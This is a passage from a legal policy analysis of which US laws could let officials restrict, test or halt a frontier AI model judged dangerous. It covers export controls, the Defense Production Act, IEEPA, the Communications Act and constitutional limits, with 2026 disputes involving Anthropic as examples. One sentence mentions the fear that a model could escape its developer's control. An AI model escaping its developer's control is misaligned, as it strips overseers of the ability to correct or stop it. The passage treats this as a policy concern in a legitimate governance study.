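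One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The American company, which has employees in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows.

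Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects from some trade restrictions. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this protection as a limit that the export regulations lack. But section 4817 forbids the secretary to use the section's emerging-technology power on anything the protection covers. Legion's argument was therefore relevant to at least one of Lutnick's two grounds, though no court seems to have decided whether an AI model counts as informational material.

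Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The case ended without a ruling, so the main questions remain open.

Withdrawing a control can end a lawsuit even if the company wants to continue. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), the D.C. Circuit dismissed an arms exporter's appeal as moot after the State Department agreed to stop denying its licence applications. Courts sometimes let a case continue if the government could easily resume what it was doing, and Legion could have argued this more easily because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Even so, a short order can have most of its effect before a judge decides whether it is lawful.

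### What officials have said since

Senior officials still present export controls as an option for the next case. At the July hearing, a member of Congress asked how the government could get another developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the president's June order. That process is formally voluntary, so Kessler was describing export controls as a penalty for declining it.

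In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further. He agreed, when asked, that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, citing earlier limits on exporting encryption. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force and is responsible for the government's relationship with the developers.

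Michael also said that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. The phone call and the letter were more than four hours apart, so his account can be right only if Anthropic's final refusal came in mid-afternoon.

These statements could hurt the government in court. Section 744.22 allows officials to require a licence because of a risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. A developer's refusal to cooperate may make that risk harder to assess, but the refusal is not itself that risk. If officials imposed a control mainly to discipline a company, the company could cite the officials' statements as evidence of that motive.

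Kessler expected the government to write more rules on model releases. BIS does not appear to have published any such rule on AI models by early December. No similar letter to another developer has become public, but these letters are private, so one could exist. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, to publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. That would give every developer the same warning, but it would not settle whether remote use is an export.

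### Four cases

If a developer concludes that its new model belongs in its top capability tier, BIS's power to restrict the model depends on where the weights are and who uses them.

**The developer sends the weights abroad.** This is an export in the ordinary sense and the government's clearest case. Copying the weights to a data centre in another country would probably count as an export, even if the developer ran the data centre. But no standing rule seems to require a licence for most such transfers, since the Biden-era control on weights is no longer in force. BIS would have to learn of the plan and send the developer a letter requiring a licence before the transfer. It would have the strongest legal footing if the weights were going somewhere with a real risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. To stop transfers to every country, BIS would do better to complete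 the identification process in section 4817.

**A foreign employee handles the weights in the United States.** If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco can copy or inspect the weights, the developer has probably made a deemed export to Canada. The Harvard Law Review essay and Rozenshtein both treat weights as technology, which the deemed-export rule covers. A developer could reply that weights are more like object code, which the rule exempts, because people cannot read them and only a computer can use them. No court appears to have ruled on this.

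Rozenshtein warns that such a control could also backfire by excluding researchers the developer needs to fix the problem. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, which restored their access to Mythos 5 but not to Fable 5. Such a control would not affect employees who are permanent residents.

**A foreign customer uses the model over the internet.** The customer receives only answers, and the weights don't move. The three advisory opinions and the definition of release weaken the government's case. Its case is stronger if it can show large-scale distillation or answers that contain controlled technology. The June order still worked in practice because Anthropic obeyed it without waiting for a court ruling.

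Lutnick's order cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have cut off foreigners and kept serving Americans. As companies add identity checks for their most powerful models, as OpenAI has for Astra's advanced cyber functions, a similar order will be less likely to take a model offline completely.

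**American staff use an unreleased model on American servers.** Nothing leaves the country and no foreign national receives anything, so there is no export and no deemed export. The regulations also cover a "transfer (in-country)", but that means a transfer within a single foreign country. BIS therefore has nothing to license, however dangerous the model is.

A top-tier finding may mostly concern a model still inside the company, because the dangers that separate Critical from High at OpenAI begin before anyone outside has used the model. Export controls could keep foreign employees away from such a model, which might slow the work at a company that employs many of them. But the company knows its employees' nationalities, so it could reassign the work to citizens and permanent residents and continue. BIS could not order it to stop training, add safeguards or let government testers in. Officials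 would need a law that applies to what a company does domestically.

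## Can the Defense Production Act compel a developer to stop or to hand over a model?

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry to meet national defence needs. It applies inside the United States, so unlike export controls, it can cover a model that never leaves its developer's servers. Officials could probably use it to get information about a top-tier model, and perhaps to get access to one. But it does not clearly let them order a developer to stop training, and it no longer lets them seize property.

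The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse after the Korean War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. Congress repealed the title that had contained it in 2009, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's edition of the code. Title I (orders and allocation), Title III (money) and Title VII (information, industry agreements and definitions) remain.

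### Is the act in force?

Most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the expiry date from 30 September to Friday, 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and the U.S. Government Publishing Office's official text, *Defense Production Act of 1950*, includes amendments up to that day. The expiring parts are therefore still in force in the first week of December.

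Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act's powers, since the act has broad support. In July the House passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*, though no long extension seems to have become law yet. Even a short gap would matter in a crisis. The act also lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and agencies then could not issue new priority contracts or add priority to existing ones, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains.

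A few sections of the Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). They include section 707, which protects companies from liability for obeying an order, and section 708, which covers agreements between competitors.

### Can a priority order demand a model the company does not sell?

The first of Section 101's two powers lets the president require a company to perform a defence contract before its other work, and to accept the contract if the president finds the company capable of performing it. Officials use this power by putting a rating on an order. A DO-rated order goes ahead of ordinary business, and a DX-rated order goes ahead of both. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, also runs this system.

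The Act applies straightforwardly to a model already on sale. The government could buy access and have its order filled before other customers' orders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls this power well established and notes that agencies regularly use it to buy software and IT services.

However, a top-tier model may not be on sale. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. Officials can remove that exception only if the statute lets them demand such an item, and lawyers disagree about whether it does. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security read the statute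 broadly, as requiring a company to accept contracts even for products it does not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to write such a power more clearly.

The statute does help the government on one point, because it covers any company capable of performing the contract, even one that does not usually do that kind of work. A developer whose staff use a model every day is plainly capable of letting government testers use it too. The low-refusal version that testers would want may already exist, so the developer might not have to build anything. The developer could answer that an internal research tool is not a product and that it has never offered anyone terms for using it. The government probably has the stronger argument if it asks for a few weeks of testing on the developer's own servers.

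The government's position is weaker if it asks for the weights, because a company that sells only API access supplies a service, and a copy of the weights is a very different item. Even if the government won, the developer would keep the original, and the order would not by itself stop it from training the model further or using it internally.

An order to change the model would be harder still to defend. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model on new contract terms. The government could argue that the act defines services to include developing a critical technology item. But courts are wary of large powers that agencies find in vague text. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request because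 Congress had chosen not to grant the authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a much weaker legal basis than the DPA, so the comparison is suggestive at most. The same objection would apply whether officials wanted a developer to remove safeguards or add them.

### Could allocation starve a training run?

The second power in section 101 is broader. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way and on whatever conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production.

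Training a large model takes many specialised chips working together. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests two ways the government could use Title I of the Act to exploit this. It could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its licensing requirements, or order companies that don't meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous frontier models. The institute, a legal research organisation, included these ideas for completeness, but considered them unlikely and called them an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I.

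On the broad reading, such orders are lawful because the text sets almost no limit on the conditions. The Commerce Department's regulations also support this reading, since they provide for an allocation directive that can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit it from using particular facilities. In April 2020, FEMA relied on the allocation power to bar exports of certain respirators, surgical masks and surgical gloves without its approval.

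Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, reads the act narrowly. Mehra argues that it exists to make sure critical goods are available when the country needs them, and that its declared policy, its structure and most of its history concern production and supply. Mehra thinks presidents have already stretched it too far, as when Trump directed meat-processing plants to stay open during the pandemic and Biden used it to speed up baby formula production.

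Part of this argument is weak for a model like Astra. The act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, which it defines to include computer systems whose destruction would debilitate national security. A model that can break into many hardened critical systems threatens that infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI notes that guidance from the committee coordinating the act's use also lists cyberattacks among the dangers that priorities and allocations may address.

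Mehra's point about supply is much harder to answer. FEMA kept masks in the country for American hospitals, and the government rationed copper to supply arms factories. In each case, officials restricted one use to supply another. If the government took a developer's chips only to stop training, there would be no other use to supply. The Commerce Department's regulations also support Mehra's point, because they reserve allocation mainly for shortages that priority orders cannot fix and require officials to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. An order aimed at one laboratory would be difficult to reconcile with those rules.

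The statute also limits the president's power under section 101 to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a general condition on using Title I, but section 101(b) requires them only for control of general distribution. The government could therefore argue that it does not need them for an order to a single company, or for rented computing time, which is arguably a service and not a material.

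Officials would have their best case if they really needed the computing power. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can discover flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids. The government could direct the developer's data centres to spend the next two months finding and fixing those flaws, which would also leave little capacity for training. It could also require the developer to serve approved defenders before anyone else, which might delay a public release. Both orders would supply something national defence needs, but the government would need a concrete plan for using the capacity and money to pay for it.

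Depriving a training run of computing power would not affect the model that already exists. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a few hundred employees could keep using it. Its weights would also be no safer from theft.

Allocation would be a drastic step, because the government has hardly used this power since the Korean War. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that allocation might suit an emergency, such as a war or a rival country's AI breakthrough that creates a decisive security advantage. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would prevent the president from using Title I without a declared national emergency or natural disaster, or a public health emergency. It would also limit controls on civilian distribution to one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives,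 2026). A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August.

### Industry surveys and inspections

Section 705 better suits a government that only wants to know what a developer has found. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, and inspect a company's records, premises or property. The president may use these powers only to administer or enforce the act, which includes studying whether American industry can support the national defence. The Biden administration relied on this section for the AI reporting requirement that Trump revoked in 2025.

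BIS has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, and it last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A permanent duty to report every dangerous model would be more unusual. Mehra accepts that the section was a plausible source for Biden's reporting duty, but argues that the duty had too little to do with production or supply. The institute considers the main public objections legally dubious, though it concedes that ongoing reporting in peacetime is aggressive by historical standards.

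A targeted demand would avoid much of this dispute. If OpenAI or another developer announced that it could not rule out top-tier capability in a model, BIS could ask for the test results, the security arrangements for the weights and a list of the model's users. These are ordinary questions to ask a company that the armed forces may depend on. But officials must know whom to ask and when, so a standing duty to report would be more useful than an occasional subpoena.

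Section 705 might also support government testing, since it allows inspection of property and a model is property. But running thousands of hacking tests on a model is more than looking at it, and a court could decide that Congress meant something closer to a factory visit. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

### Could competitors agree to pause?

Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint pause in training could look like one. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defence. Companies then have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases for what they do under those agreements. The Institute for Law & AI lists agreements to pause, or to set a pace for the growth of training runs, among the possible uses.

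The president must first find that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. The earlier objection that a pause supplies nothing seems weaker here than it is for allocation, because an agreement to wait while defenders repair critical software would help protect infrastructure, and the companies would have chosen it.

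This makes section 708 the most promising part of the act for stopping work at several companies at once, and it does not expire on 11 December. It could partly meet Anthropic's objection that a developer who pauses alone only lets its rivals catch up. But officials cannot force anyone to join, and one important developer could ruin the agreement for the rest by refusing. The antitrust defence applies only to American law. Six developers signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, but neither the White House nor the companies appear to have used section 708 for it.

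### Money and penalties

Title III lets the president spend money on loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies that expand the supply of things the country needs for its defence. In October the Trump administration announced that it would use DPA funds to raise fuel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported. According to Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, the government may also buy equipment and install it in private industrial facilities. It might therefore be able to pay for stronger protection of a developer's weights and attach safety conditions to the contract. But a company that raises tens of billions of dollars from investors may not want the money on those terms.

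A person who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February, so the fine would be negligible, but the possibility of prison would matter to its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days.

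A cloud company ordered to cut off a developer would have less reason to contest the order, because Section 707 protects the company from paying damages for obeying, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

### How far each part reaches

The table compares the act with the seven things a government might want to do once it suspects a model has reached the top tier.

| Aim | Most useful part of the act | How far it reaches |
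|---|---|---|
| Learn of the finding | Section 705, information | Probably far enough for a specific demand. A standing duty to report is more open to challenge. |
| Test the model | A priority order, or inspection under section 705 | Uncertain. The case is best for a short test on the developer's servers. |
| Delay the release | Allocation under section 101 | Doubtful, unless defence users need the capacity first. |
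| Withdraw a released model | Allocation under section 101 | Doubtful for the same reason, and useless once the weights are public. |
| Stop training or internal use | Allocation of computing power, or a joint pause under section 708 | Allocation might slow a large run but would hardly affect internal use. A joint pause needs the companies' consent. |
| Secure the weights | Title III, money | The government can pay for protection and set conditions if the company agrees. |
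| Take control of the model | A priority order | Perhaps a copy or access. The government cannot take the developer's own copy. |

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in a dispute over how the armed forces could use its model Claude. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to agree.

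On one of Rozenshtein's two readings, the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms, and that the Act's allocation power lets it set those terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Bullock thought neither argument was a "slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favoured the government.

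The Pentagon might instead have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in safety behaviour. Rozenshtein considered that much harder to justify, because the retrained model would look like a new product and because forcing a company to change what its model expresses raises an unsettled free-speech question.

No DPA order against Anthropic has become public, so the government never had to choose between these arguments. Rozenshtein observed at the time that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by then. Anthropic refused, which shows that a company can resist such a threat, but the meaning of section 101 remains as uncertain as before.

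### The supply-chain risk designation

Instead of compelling Anthropic, the government then designated it a supply-chain risk, which excludes its products from certain government systems and contracts. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, dates the designation to February and names two legal bases, one in Pentagon procurement law and one in a law on technology supply chains across the federal government. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

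The designation is hard to reconcile with the earlier threat to use the DPA. As Rozenshtein pointed out, a DPA order would have depended on Anthropic's technology being essential to national defence, but in the designation the government treated the same technology as a danger to it. The government could reply that a valuable product may still be unreliable while its maker insists on limits. That would be a reason to buy from someone else, but a less obvious reason to declare the company a security risk.

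On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That designation was made under a different law, so the California ruling did not remove the one that the appeals court upheld.

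On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The full court does not appear to have announced a decision since.

### Looser limits or tighter ones

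In this dispute the government wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits on how customers could use a model. After a top-tier finding, it might want a developer to tighten them, which the same powers would not necessarily allow. A demand for Claude with fewer restrictions is at least a demand for supply, which suits the DPA. Requiring a company to keep a model from the public, or to stop improving it, would reduce supply, so officials would have to connect the requirement to some other defence need, such as giving defenders the capacity first.

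A supply-chain designation is even less suited to the task. It can cost a developer a great deal of money and badly damage its reputation, but it does not restrict what the company trains, uses internally or sells to most private customers. Anthropic kept releasing new models after the designation, and when officials wanted Fable 5 offline, they used export controls.

The appeals court's reasoning may also cause trouble for safety. The Pentagon reasonably worries that a supplier could alter or withdraw a model during an operation. But a developer also needs to be able to change a model, monitor its use and switch it off in order to respond if the model turns out to be dangerous. Grogan argues that governments will prefer to hold the weights themselves so that no supplier can take the model away. If the Pentagon held the weights of a top-tier model on those terms, the developer could no longer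 recall that copy.

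## Which other emergency powers exist, and what would the courts allow?

None of the remaining emergency powers clearly lets US officials order a developer to stop training a top-tier model or using it internally. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers only dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, Congress wrote the Communications Act for radio and telephone networks, and the other powers are narrower still. If the president ordered a developer to stop without relying on any statute, the developer would probably win in court. A judge might leave the order in place for weeks or months before deciding if it were backed by a plausible statute and alarming evidence.

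### What a declaration of emergency does

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared on the Senate floor that AI was a national emergency. The speech changed no law, because only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). The Senate held no vote after the speech, and Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI has been in committee since September.

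Declaring a national emergency lets a president use only the emergency powers that Congress has already written into other statutes. Under the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by Executive order*, officials may not use any of these powers until the president specifies the provision they will act under. If President Trump declared an AI emergency without specifying a provision, developers could carry on as before.

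Presidents can easily declare a national emergency because the National Emergencies Act does not define the term, but Congress has difficulty ending one because it needs a joint resolution, which the president may veto. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, as presidents often do. Once it lapses, officials must generally stop using the powers that depended on it, according to a Department of Justice (2016) opinion. The Institute for Law & AI counted 71 emergencies under the act since 1976, of which 65 relied solely or mainly on IEEPA.

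### IEEPA needs a foreign threat and a foreign interest

To use IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president may then block, regulate or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, according to the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*. That could cover sending model weights to a data centre abroad, licensing a model to a foreign government or selling API access to foreign customers. The president may also demand sworn reports and business records about these dealings, which could help officials learn what a model can do and who is using it.

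President Biden used IEEPA for AI in 2023. He relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The rule the department proposed in January 2024 would also have made those companies report foreign customers whose purchases could let them train a model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The Institute for Law & AI found this use of IEEPA much less controversial than Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, probably because it was aimed at foreigners.

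A model built in San Francisco is a domestic product, so officials would have to show that the threat was foreign. They could do this honestly if they feared that Chinese spies would steal the weights, or that criminals abroad would use the model against American hospitals. It would be much harder if they feared that the model would escape its developer's control or speed up AI research inside the company. The act lets the president use its powers only to deal with the foreign threat named in the declaration.

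There is also no obvious foreign interest when American staff use an unreleased model on American servers. The government might point to a developer's foreign investors, since the act covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest". But the law generally treats a company's property as belonging to the company, not its shareholders. If a few foreign shareholders were enough, IEEPA would cover the property of almost every large American company, and a court would probably want clearer language from Congress before accepting that.

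Even for foreign customers, IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. Congress added this exception in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from countries under embargo.

In 2020 the exception defeated President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The Commerce Department had forbidden American companies to distribute the app, host it or carry its traffic. The government presented these as rules about business services, but a federal judge in Pennsylvania looked at their effect, which was to stop more than 100 million Americans from sharing videos with each other and with users abroad. The judge blocked the ban despite the government's warning that this would constrain the president (Jeydel and Egan, 2021, *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok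 and other Chinese Mobile Applications*). That December, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached the same conclusion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020).

If IEEPA's exception for informational materials covers a dance video, it probably also covers a chatbot's written answer. The government would have a better argument for restricting AI agents, because a model that breaks into a network for a foreign customer is doing more than exporting information. The Institute for Law & AI considers it unclear whether the exception covers model weights. The exception leaves out some items that older export laws controlled, but Congress repealed those provisions in 2018, so a court would have to decide how much of that limit still applies.

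### Closing radio stations and wire facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 appears to be the broadest emergency power, but its trigger depends on the kind of facility. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes it as letting the president control or close communications facilities in wartime or a national emergency. Under the U.S. Code, the president may close radio stations after proclaiming any national emergency, but may close a "facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States.

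The wire power matters more for AI, because customers' requests reach a data centre mostly by cable. During a war or the threat of one, the government could argue that a data centre serving a model online is a wire facility. It could then close the building, remove the equipment, or take over the facility and pay the owner. On paper, this could achieve almost everything a government might want, including stopping training and internal use.

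A court would probably resist that reading, because a data centre mainly computes and a training run can proceed without any customers connected. Congress added the wire power in 1942 with telephone and telegraph networks in mind. A congressional report on the bill explained that presidents had been able to take over wire systems during the First World War but had since lost that authority.

In a peacetime emergency, the president has only the radio power. It covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation across a wide range of frequencies, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks these could arguably include most servers. But the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress chose these words in 1951 because it worried that transmitters might guide an enemy, and AI chips seem unsuited to that use.

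Officials have read the radio power broadly before. In an early opinion, the Department of Justice advised that the president could control any radio station to stop messages that would harm national security. President Roosevelt issued an order on the control of radio stations three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But nobody appears to have used section 706 against a computer, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks it is unlikely to be used for AI.

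### Narrower powers

Several other laws could help with part of the problem. Most of them don't depend on a declared emergency.

| Power | Trigger | What it permits | Use after a top-tier finding | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application that a defence agency thinks would harm national security if published | An order to keep the invention secret, and a delay in granting the patent | Keep a new training method from spreading | Useless if the developer does not apply for a patent |
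| Atomic Energy Act | Disclosure of "restricted data", mainly about nuclear weapons | Prosecution, or a court order against disclosure | Delay the release of a model that reveals weapon designs | Does not cover hacking, pathogens or automated research |
| CISA emergency directives | A serious threat to the computer systems of federal civilian agencies | Orders to those agencies | Make agencies repair their systems or stop using the model | Cannot bind the developer |
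| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), section 6(b) | The commission decides to study an industry | Compulsory reports, even if nobody suspects wrongdoing | Learn of the finding | Cannot stop anything |
| FTC, section 5 | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Lawsuits, and settlements with safety conditions | Require safeguards or withdraw a model | Slow, and designed to protect consumers |
| Biological weapons law | Someone knowingly develops a biological weapon or helps others to | Prosecution, or a court order against the conduct | Delay the release of a model that helps make pathogens | The government must prove knowledge |

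Under the Invention Secrecy Act, a secrecy order can last for the whole of a declared emergency and six months afterwards, without the usual yearly renewal. But developers mostly keep their weights and methods secret rather than patenting them, so the patent office has little to act on. A secrecy order also restricts disclosure, and would not stop a developer from using its own invention.

Unusually, the government treats restricted data as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never worked for the government or saw a classified document. A model could therefore produce restricted data by working out a weapon design from public sources. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the Energy Department could require permits for models likely to do this, but expects free-speech objections. The government would also have to show that the developer had reason to believe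 the data would harm the United States or help a foreign country. This power would not have applied to Astra's Critical finding, which was about cybersecurity.

CISA, the cybersecurity agency, could do more to protect the public than to control the developer. If a developer shared the flaws its model had found in a common operating system, CISA could order civilian agencies to install the fixes within days. A 2022 law also directs CISA to collect reports of serious cyber incidents from companies in critical sectors, but a test result showing that a model could cause such an incident does not count as one.

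The FTC's power to demand information may be the most useful of these, because the agency could ask every frontier developer for its capability findings without proving that any of them broke the law. In 2025 it used this power to question OpenAI, Meta and several other companies about companion chatbots. But the FTC lacks the national-security agencies' capacity for classified testing, so it might have trouble judging the answers.

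Section 5 could also give a safety framework some legal force. If a developer told customers that it would halt work on a Critical model until certain protections were in place, and then secretly continued, the FTC could call the promise deceptive. It would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. To call a practice unfair, the FTC would have to show that the practice was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh. The FTC has reached settlements that required companies to delete models trained on illegally collected data, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that consumer law is suited to dangers such as weapons development.

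The government could also put safety conditions in its contracts. The Institute for Law & AI expects courts to accept these conditions if they have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. A developer could avoid the conditions by giving up federal business, unless officials barred other contractors from dealing with it.

### An order with no statute behind it

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, on President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike. His lawyers argued that the Constitution let him seize the mills to keep weapons production going. The Supreme Court rejected that argument less than two months later, by six votes to three.

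Judges still rely on Justice Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Jackson wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress has decided. An order to stop training would probably fall in the uncertain group, since Congress has passed no law on the subject. Seizing the weights would be harder to defend, because Congress has repealed the requisition power in the Defense Production Act. The government could reply that repealing a power does not forbid its use, but Truman's lawyers lost with a similar argument.

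The answer might be different if a model were already attacking American systems. Most lawyers accept that the president may respond to a sudden attack without waiting for Congress, and this power might cover disconnecting the data centre the attack came from. It probably would not apply if a test had only shown that a model could carry out such an attack.

### What the tariff ruling means for AI

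On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. President Trump had relied on the power to "regulate" imports, but the Court held that this word does not include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The majority noted that when Congress wants the president to have the power to impose tariffs, it names them and sets limits on them, and that no earlier president had found that power in IEEPA.

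The ruling leaves room for some uses of IEEPA on AI. The act expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" foreign transactions, and the Court treated such bans as an ordinary use of the act. A ban on sending model weights to a Chinese company would therefore be much easier to defend than a tariff. The ruling is more damaging to an order that depends on stretching the meaning of a statutory term, such as one that treats a data centre as a navigational aid.

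Chief Justice Roberts would have gone further and applied the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to have clear authorisation from Congress before it takes a decision of great economic and political significance. The Court applied the doctrine to power-plant emissions in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Roberts saw no exception for emergency statutes, and quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion, so it isn't binding. The three liberal justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

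A halt to frontier training would surely count as a major question, given how much money and public interest are at stake. Mark and Scher (2025) favour an approval system for dangerous models, but conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to create it. The government's best reply is that Roberts relied heavily on the power to tax, which belongs to Congress alone in peacetime. The president has some constitutional authority of his own over national security, and Roberts left open how the major questions doctrine would apply there.

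### Does the Constitution protect code and model answers?

In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein used the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to challenge export controls on encryption. He wanted to publish the source code of a program called Snuffle without a government licence. A district court agreed that the code was speech, as did a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco in 1999. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's decision, and the Supreme Court never considered the case.

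The panel protected source code because programmers use it to communicate with each other, but did not extend that protection to object code. By the same reasoning, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also expect the First Amendment to protect text that people create with a model, but not to give the model speech rights of its own.

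Whether an order survived a free speech challenge would depend on what it forbade. An order to stop a training run mostly restricts what a company's computers do, so free speech is probably a weak objection to it. An order to switch off a popular model would interfere with what millions of people read and write, so a judge would look at it more closely. An order forbidding engineers to publish their research would be the hardest to defend.

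That last order would be a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech before it happens. The leading case on dangerous technical information is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to publish an article, based largely on public sources, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, fearing that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

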